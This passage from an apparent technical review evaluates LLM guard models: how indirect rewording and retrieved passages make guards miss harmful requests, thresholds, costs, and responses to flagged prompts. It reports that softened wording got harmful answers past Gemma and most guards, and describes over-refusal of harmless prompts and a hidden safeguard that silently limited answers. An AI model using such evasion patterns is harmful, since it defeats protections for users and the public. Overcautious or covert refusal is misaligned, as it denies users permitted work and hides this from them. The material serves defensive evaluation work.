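Most benchmarks give a guard model full credit for catching a prompt that the primary model would have refused anyway, though this adds little protection. Karne therefore separated the requests that a primary model answers from those it refuses. The test used 647 harmful requests from three public sets, each in an indirect, a plain and a blunt version. Two judge models checked that the versions had the same aim, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Karne sent each version to Google's Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted a request as answered if any of the eight replies complied.

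Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the plain ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne set each guard to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The share of harmful requests flagged was then:

| Guard | Blunt | Plain | Indirect | Indirect, refused by Gemma | Indirect, answered by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94% | 77% | 15% | 26% | 4% |
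| Qwen3Guard 8B | 99% | 89% | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 76% | 74% | 59% | 63% | 55% |

Llama Guard 3 caught just 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, though it would look nearly perfect to an operator who tested only blunt requests.

To check whether the indirect requests were milder, and Gemma therefore right to answer them, Karne had two graders compare the answers with the original request. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered in a softer version, 297 led to at least one answer that both graders rated harmful.

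The guards and Gemma both seem to mistake blunt language for a sign of harm. Karne tested this inside Qwen3Guard by taking the average difference between its activations for blunt and indirect requests and adding it to the activations for indirect ones. The share of indirect requests flagged rose from 26% to 100%, though their text hadn't changed. A difference computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so the verdicts changed mostly because of directness, not harm.

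Screens that read Gemma's activations also missed most of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Two probes and a version of Latent Guard caught only 21% to 24% of them. Combining screens barely helped. When a pair flagged any prompt that either screen flagged, and its combined false-alarm rate was held to 1%, no pair did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, both screens missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

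Training helped much more, but the harmless examples had to match the harmful ones. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests in all three versions and tested it on the rest:

| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original guard) | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in three versions, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% |
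| Harmful and harmless requests, both in three versions | 89% | 1.1% |

When the harmless training prompts were worded ordinarily, only prompts labeled "unsafe" used indirect wording, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. Rewriting the harmless prompts in the same three ways removed most of that error. However, the guard trained with these rewritten prompts flagged 9% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, up from 0.4% for the original guard.

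### A guard in front of its own family's model

None of these benchmarks was designed to test whether a guard performs differently on prompts meant for a model from its own family than on prompts meant for a model from another. Most couldn't test this because they have no primary model. Karne comes closest, because a second run of the test replaced Gemma with Qwen3-32B, from the same family as Qwen3Guard. The table shows the share of requests each guard missed, out of those the primary model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

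| Guard | Gemma-4-31B (344 requests) | Qwen3-32B (470 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 93% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard | 71% | 62% |
| WildGuard | 51% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 44% | 41% |

If Qwen3Guard shared special blind spots with Qwen3-32B, it should have missed relatively more in the second column. Instead, the share it missed fell by nine points, compared with about three for the other guards. This evidence is inconclusive because it covers only one related pair, and the two models answered different sets of requests. But it gives operators of Qwen models no reason to avoid Qwen's guard.

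### Harmless documents around the prompt

Many company assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the user's question. The sidecar may then receive a question surrounded by several pages of harmless text. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, measured what this does to a guard's verdict:

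1. They took 6,795 harmful questions from seven public benchmarks and had each guard judge the questions alone.
2. For each question, a search program picked the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia.
3. The guard judged the question again, now together with the passages.
4. A changed verdict counted as a flip, and the flip rate was the number of flips divided by the number of questions.

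The study tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, with Llama Guard's template. Verdicts flipped for 3% to 24% of the questions, depending on the guard, and for 10.9% on average. An average of 72% of the flips were from "unsafe" to "safe", each a new mistake because every question was harmful. The miss rate rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points.

Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, flipping on 24% of the questions. About 90% of those flips were for the worse, so its miss rate rose by a net 19 points or so (0.24 × (0.90 − 0.10)). Both gpt-oss models flipped less often than any Llama Guard model.

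Almost any added text seems able to change these guards' verdicts, and neither its length nor its relevance explains the effect well. A single passage caused most of the verdict flips, and adding more had a modest effect on how often verdicts flipped. For some guards, though, more passages increased the share of flips that were for the worse. For Llama Guard 4, that share was 55% with one passage and 95% with ten. When random passages replaced relevant ones, Llama Guard 3 and the gpt-oss models flipped less often, but Llama Guard 4 flipped more often.

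A guard that judges prompts consistently may still judge answers inconsistently. When the guards judged answers as well, their verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases on average. gpt-oss-20b, the second most stable on prompts, was the least stable on answers. Asking the gpt-oss models to reason for longer, or telling the guards to expect retrieved passages, helped only marginally.

An operator can avoid the problem by sending the sidecar the user's question before the software adds the documents. But the guard then can't detect an instruction planted in a document. Oblakov and colleagues leave this danger out of their tests for the same reason. Checking the question and each passage separately would address both problems, but it would require several checks for every prompt.

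### Other languages

*Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) includes a test with 100 simple harmful prompts in six languages. The paper gives F1 scores, but with no harmless prompts in the set every flag is correct, so the scores convert directly into the number of prompts caught:

| Guard | English | Chinese | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
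| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98 | 85 | 88 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 98 | 90 | 93 | 91 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 52 | 45 | 44 | 35 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 83 | 87 | 79 | 74 |

The two Llama Guards performed equally well in English, but the smaller one missed 39 of the Bengali prompts and the larger one only nine. F1 understates how much worse the smaller model did in Bengali, since its score falls only from 99 to 76.

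A large guard model can still score much lower in a language other than English. In a test on answers reported in *OpenGuardrails* (2025), the F1 of the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 falls from 66 in English to 47 in Arabic, and that of WildGuard falls from 75 to 44. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 76 in both languages. Qwen trained its guards on examples in many languages, which probably matters more here than the number of parameters.

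### Thresholds, policies and conversations

A threshold that suits one kind of text may not suit another. Oblakov and colleagues use a fixed threshold of 0.5 for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests in ordinary spelling but 26% of those typed with the wrong keyboard layout. A score of 0.6 therefore means something different in the two cases, and an operator who sets the threshold on clean text will get far more false alarms on text typed in the wrong layout.

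A guard model can rank prompts well and still miss many harmful ones. In Karne's test, WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on indirect requests but flagged only 54% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Many harmful requests scored higher than most harmless prompts but still fell below the threshold.

A guard's score also depends on the subject of the prompts. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama Guard 3 1B and ShieldGemma 2B each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries, although ShieldGemma 2B caught only 52 of the 100 simple English prompts above. ShieldGemma 2B also had a lower false-alarm rate on the medical test, 1.3% compared with Llama Guard's 6.4%. The medical test measured the guard and the chat model together, so the chat model's own refusals may account for part of the better result. Even so, a hospital that relied on the general test would have rejected a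 guard that worked well on medical queries.

Benchmarks seldom test the rules a particular company has to follow. *PolyGuard*, a policy dataset unrelated to the multilingual guard of the same name, criticises existing tests for using improvised lists of harms and points out that the same category can mean different things in different fields. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its test cases from regional AI regulations in their original languages. Some guards, including Qwen3Guard according to *TRACE*, don't accept user-defined categories.

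Long conversations are the largest gap in this evidence. Oblakov and colleagues, Karne and Artificial Analysis all score single prompts, and GuardBench covers nothing longer than a single exchange. In Yan and colleagues' test, the guard models that did worse than refusal alarms judged each turn separately. Sending the guard the whole conversation might give better results, but it would also surround the request with much more harmless text, as in the test with Wikipedia passages.

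## False alarms, delay, cost and the handling of flagged prompts

Most tests of guard models use lists in which harmful prompts are common. In live traffic they are rare, so even a screen with a very low false-alarm rate will mostly flag harmless prompts. Suppose a chat service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and its screen catches 95 of those. The number of false alarms then depends on the other 999,900:

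| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

Anthropic reported the two middle rates for different generations of its classifiers. At a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, catching the last five harmful prompts would raise the share of correct flags only from 2.4% to 2.6%. At two minutes per flag, staff review would take about 130 hours at a false-alarm rate of 0.38% and 20 hours at 0.05%.

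False alarms fall mostly on people whose work sounds dangerous. A toxicologist may get one every day, while most users never see one. If false alarms were spread randomly across harmless prompts, a user who sent 600 such prompts a month would have a 90% chance of at least one that month at the higher rate and a 26% chance at the lower rate.

### Where to set the threshold

If a screen's score were a true probability of harm, an operator could derive the threshold from the cost of each error:

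threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag any prompt with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. But a guard's raw score is rarely a true probability, so operators usually have to compare thresholds on labelled prompts. Suppose a lower threshold catches four more harmful prompts in a million but raises the number of false alarms from 500 to 3,800. Each additional harmful prompt caught then brings 825 more false alarms, which is a poor trade for OpenAI's pet assistant but probably a good one for a screen against nerve agents.

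Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it blocks out of caution the "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Its cybersecurity policy has four categories. The screen should block everything in the top two, which include writing malware and testing a network by breaking into it. The third, low-risk dual use, includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic would like to allow most of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them. The fourth includes debugging and log analysis, and any block there is probably a false alarm.

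### Instructions with a certified miss rate

A general model that writes only "block" or "allow" has no threshold to adjust, and some commercial services don't reveal the probabilities behind the word. The operator can still change the model's written instructions. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, choose these instructions so that the miss rate stays below a limit with 90% confidence. Their simpler procedure has four steps:

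1. A program uses a language model to write 20 candidate sets of instructions, based on training examples.
2. The guard runs with each candidate on a separate set of labelled attacks, and the software counts the misses.
3. The software computes an upper bound on each candidate's true miss rate. The bound is the rate at which so few misses would occur only 0.5% of the time (the 10% allowance for error, divided among 20 candidates).
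4. It discards every candidate whose bound exceeds the limit. From the rest, it picks the one that passes the most harmless prompts.

The bound is stricter when the test set is smaller. For a limit of 10%, a candidate may miss only five attacks out of 149 (3.4%), but about 67 out of 903 (7.4%).

This procedure found nothing to certify in four of twelve settings. A second procedure, which rewrites the instructions in response to earlier results, succeeded in all twelve. Repeated testing on the same attacks would normally invalidate the guarantee, so the second procedure limits what the rewriting model can learn about them. The table gives the second procedure's results with gpt-5.4-mini as the guard. One dataset contains instructions hidden inside documents, and the other contains direct attacks.

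| Limit on misses | Hidden attacks missed | Harmless documents blocked | Direct attacks missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting instructions) | 38% | 7% | 35% | 3% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 22% | 4% | 6% |

Jawad and colleagues then redrew the hidden-attack data 50 times, with gpt-4o-mini as the guard. At a miss-rate limit of 20%, the procedure certified instructions in 49 of the 50 draws, and all 49 stayed below the limit on new data. Their miss rate averaged only 9%, so the procedure is cautious and probably blocks more harmless text than necessary.

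The guarantee covers misses but sets no limit on false alarms. A screen that blocked 11% of harmless traffic would raise about 110,000 false alarms in the million prompts above. The guarantee also holds only if future attacks resemble the test set, and it does not cover an attacker who keeps trying. In a side test with 30 attacks, the instructions certified at 10% let through at most 7% of them (two attacks), even after 100 variants of each. Instructions from an ordinary optimiser let through 80% after 40 variants. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

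An operator could apply the same statistics to false alarms. To show with 90% confidence that the guard's false-alarm rate is below 0.05% under one fixed set of instructions, the operator would have to test it on about 4,600 harmless prompts and find none flagged. Harmless prompts are much easier to collect than attacks.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Two public tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, measure over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 handwritten harmless prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. It also has 200 harmful prompts, because a screen that passes everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts, which language models produced by rewriting harmful requests.

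Rates measured on such prompts, like SelfGrader's 6.3%, help explain where false alarms in ordinary traffic come from, but they do not apply to that traffic. If such prompts made up 1% of the million, a screen with SelfGrader's rate would raise 630 false alarms on them alone, more than the 500 that a rate of 0.05% allows for all traffic.

Claude Fable 5 is a recent example of over-refusal in a public product. When its screen flags a prompt, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article from Understanding AI, reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered this switch, though it no longer did a few days later. The switching also made it hard for outside testers to measure the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, shows that the rate of switching varied by benchmark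 and reached 100% on ProgramBench.

### Screening first or alongside

A screen that runs before the primary model adds its whole running time to the user's wait. If the two run together, the user waits only for the slower one:

- sequential: time to first word = screening time + primary model's time
- concurrent: time to first word = the longer of the two

Suppose the primary model needs 0.5 seconds to produce its first word. Islam and colleagues timed a guard without reasoning at 0.067 seconds. If that guard runs before the primary model, the user waits 0.57 seconds. If the two run concurrently, the user waits 0.5 seconds, and few people would notice the difference. With ARBITER, which reasons for 0.664 seconds, the wait is 1.16 seconds in sequence and 0.66 seconds concurrently. Concurrency is therefore most useful with slow screens. With concurrent screening, the operator has to hold back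 the first words until the verdict arrives, or the user may read part of an answer that the system then withdraws.

The wasted computation is usually small. With a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, the system discards about that share of the primary model's answers. The waste would be serious only with a screen like Anthropic's first prototype, which would have refused 44% of traffic.

Code intended to run the two calls concurrently may still run them in sequence. In OpenAI's example about pets, the log shows the main call starting only after the guardrail call has finished, and then running to the end. The calls run in sequence because the function that contacts the model halts the rest of the program while it waits. An operator who copied this code would get the same delay as with sequential screening and would still waste main-model calls on flagged prompts.

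Running the screen at the same time as the primary model is riskier when the primary model can use tools. Within a second, the model may have sent an email or deleted a file, and cancelling its answer will not undo that. The operator can let the model start writing at once but hold every tool call until the screen has cleared the prompt. This doesn't help if the prompt is harmless and the model picks up a bad instruction later, for example from a web page, so some systems also screen each action.

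mbgsec (2026), a security blog, quotes Anthropic's figures for a two-stage screen of this kind. On 10,000 real actions, the fast first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and adding the second stage reduced it to 0.4%. The share of overeager actions that the screen missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, although that figure rests on only 52 cases. The blog agrees with Anthropic's decision to put avoiding false alarms ahead of avoiding misses, while noting that security gets no new guarantees. Long tasks help explain that priority. If false alarms are independent, a harmless task of 100 actions has a 33% chance of at least one interruption at 0.4%, and at 8.5% an interruption is almost certain.

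### What a second model costs to run

The cost of screening a prompt depends on how much text the screening model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table uses these prices for a full-size primary model and its equally large original, and a tenth of these prices for a smaller sibling. It covers a million prompts of two kinds: short questions, with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and long conversations, with 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens (the averages in Anthropic's sample).

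| | Short questions | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Primary model alone | $28,000 | $178,400 |
| Added by the original, writing full answers | $28,000 (100%) | $178,400 (100%) |
| Added by the original, stopped after 20 tokens | $8,800 (31%) | $155,200 (87%) |
| Added by a sibling a tenth the size, writing one token | $800 (3%) | $15,400 (9%) |
| Added by a cascade: the sibling, then the original for 5% of traffic | $1,240 (4%) | $23,200 (13%) |

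Stopping the original after 20 tokens saves more than two thirds of its cost on short questions, if 20 tokens are enough to recognise a refusal. It saves little on long conversations, where nearly all the cost comes from reading. Services that store the processed text of earlier turns don't have to reread it, so their costs would be lower than those in the right-hand column.

The cascade costs about 50% more than the sibling alone, but the original checks every doubtful prompt. Using a linear probe as the first stage would remove most of the sibling's share of the cost, leaving about $440 for short questions. SC Media, a security news site, reports that Fable 5's safeguards work in a similar way, with a first stage that screens the model's internal activations and a second that uses a classifier.

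Checking each rule separately multiplies the cost. Six one-category checks by the sibling would cost about $4,800 for the short questions instead of $800. The developers of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, combined all their rules for screening answers into a single GPT-4o call. *Output guardrails* (2024), their record of the decision, reports that the single call was accurate in their tests and used less time and fewer tokens than separate calls. They accepted that a longer instruction might fail in ways that are harder to trace.

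### From a flag to a reply

The simplest response to a flagged prompt is a stock refusal, and HiddenLayer's patent lists harsher ones, such as blocking the sender's address. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes a more graded system for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model:

| Flagged request | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Dual-use biology and chemistry, or certain work on building advanced language models | Claude Opus 5 answers instead |
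| Offensive cybersecurity techniques | Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead |
| Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning | Blocks the request |
| Any of the first two kinds, if the user has turned switching off | Pauses, so that the user can edit the prompt or choose a weaker model |

When a flagged prompt is switched from Fable to a weaker model, the user sees a notice, and the reply shows the name of the model that wrote it. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Programmers who use Fable through Anthropic's API have to set up the switch themselves, and until they do, their software receives a stop signal instead of an answer. The screen also checks files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger it. If the user switches back to Fable, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the screen again.

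A false alarm does less harm when the flagged prompt is sent to a weaker model, because the user still gets an answer. By the formula above, this justifies a lower threshold. However, sending prompts to a weaker model protects people only where the danger comes from the stronger model's expertise, as with biological weapons. It would do little against harassment or encouragement of self-harm, since a weak model can write a cruel message just as well as a strong one can.

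Some false alarms cost the user money. Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before any output, including those about biology, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. These charges apply only to categories where it has measured the lowest false-positive rates.

A system can also handle a flagged prompt covertly. Anthropic tried this in June 2026, when Fable 5 limited help with building advanced language models without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologised, made the safeguard visible and warned that users might see more false positives. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, whereas a hidden one can have a narrower target and raise fewer false alarms.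 The argument makes sense, but a user who doesn't know that a screen has intervened can't report a false alarm and may rely on a deliberately weakened answer.

### How often Fable's safeguards intervened

Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch in June that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That could still be up to 50,000 sessions per million, most of them probably harmless, since attackers are rare. The figure can't be compared with the 0.05% of exchanges in Anthropic's earlier test, because one session can contain many exchanges and the new safeguards cover far more subjects.

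Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that it could release the model weeks or months earlier. The company then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked outside experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results should now mostly pass, but the classifier still stops much professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design.

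Cybersecurity improved less, with some users able to expect roughly 60% fewer interventions per session from September, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, that model's safeguards raise fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. None of these figures is the share of users flagged by mistake. The announcement does not include the starting number, so a fall of 85% could leave many or few false alarms.

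### Looking at the account instead of the prompt

A single flag is weak evidence that a user is an attacker, but several together can be much stronger. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a person who sends 600 harmless prompts in a month has only a 0.4% chance of three or more flags, if the errors are independent. An attacker who sends 20 harmful prompts to a screen that catches 95% of them can expect 19 flags. But false alarms are not independent. A toxicologist whose harmless prompt triggers the screen will probably trigger it again for the same reason, and could look much like the attacker.

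Anthropic partly addresses this by considering the person's identity. It uses "account trust signals" when screening requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which it says gives them access to its most capable models with classifiers that block less. A similar programme exists for life scientists. Verification gives the screen information that a prompt cannot reliably provide, since an attacker can also claim to be a toxicologist.

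More false alarms are acceptable when a system flags conversations for later review than when it blocks them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude generates a short assessment of whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and generates only a few more tokens.

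On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 mistaken flags. Refusing to answer in all of those conversations would annoy thousands of people, but if the flags go into a queue sorted by priority, most of them can wait or go unread. The comparison with another classifier does not measure how much real misuse both missed. A jailbreak that changes the model's answer may also change its assessment.

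Looking for patterns usually means storing conversations, which some companies do not allow. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened a public test of a system for such customers in November. The system looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This might suit the hospital that could not send its prompts to an outside security company.
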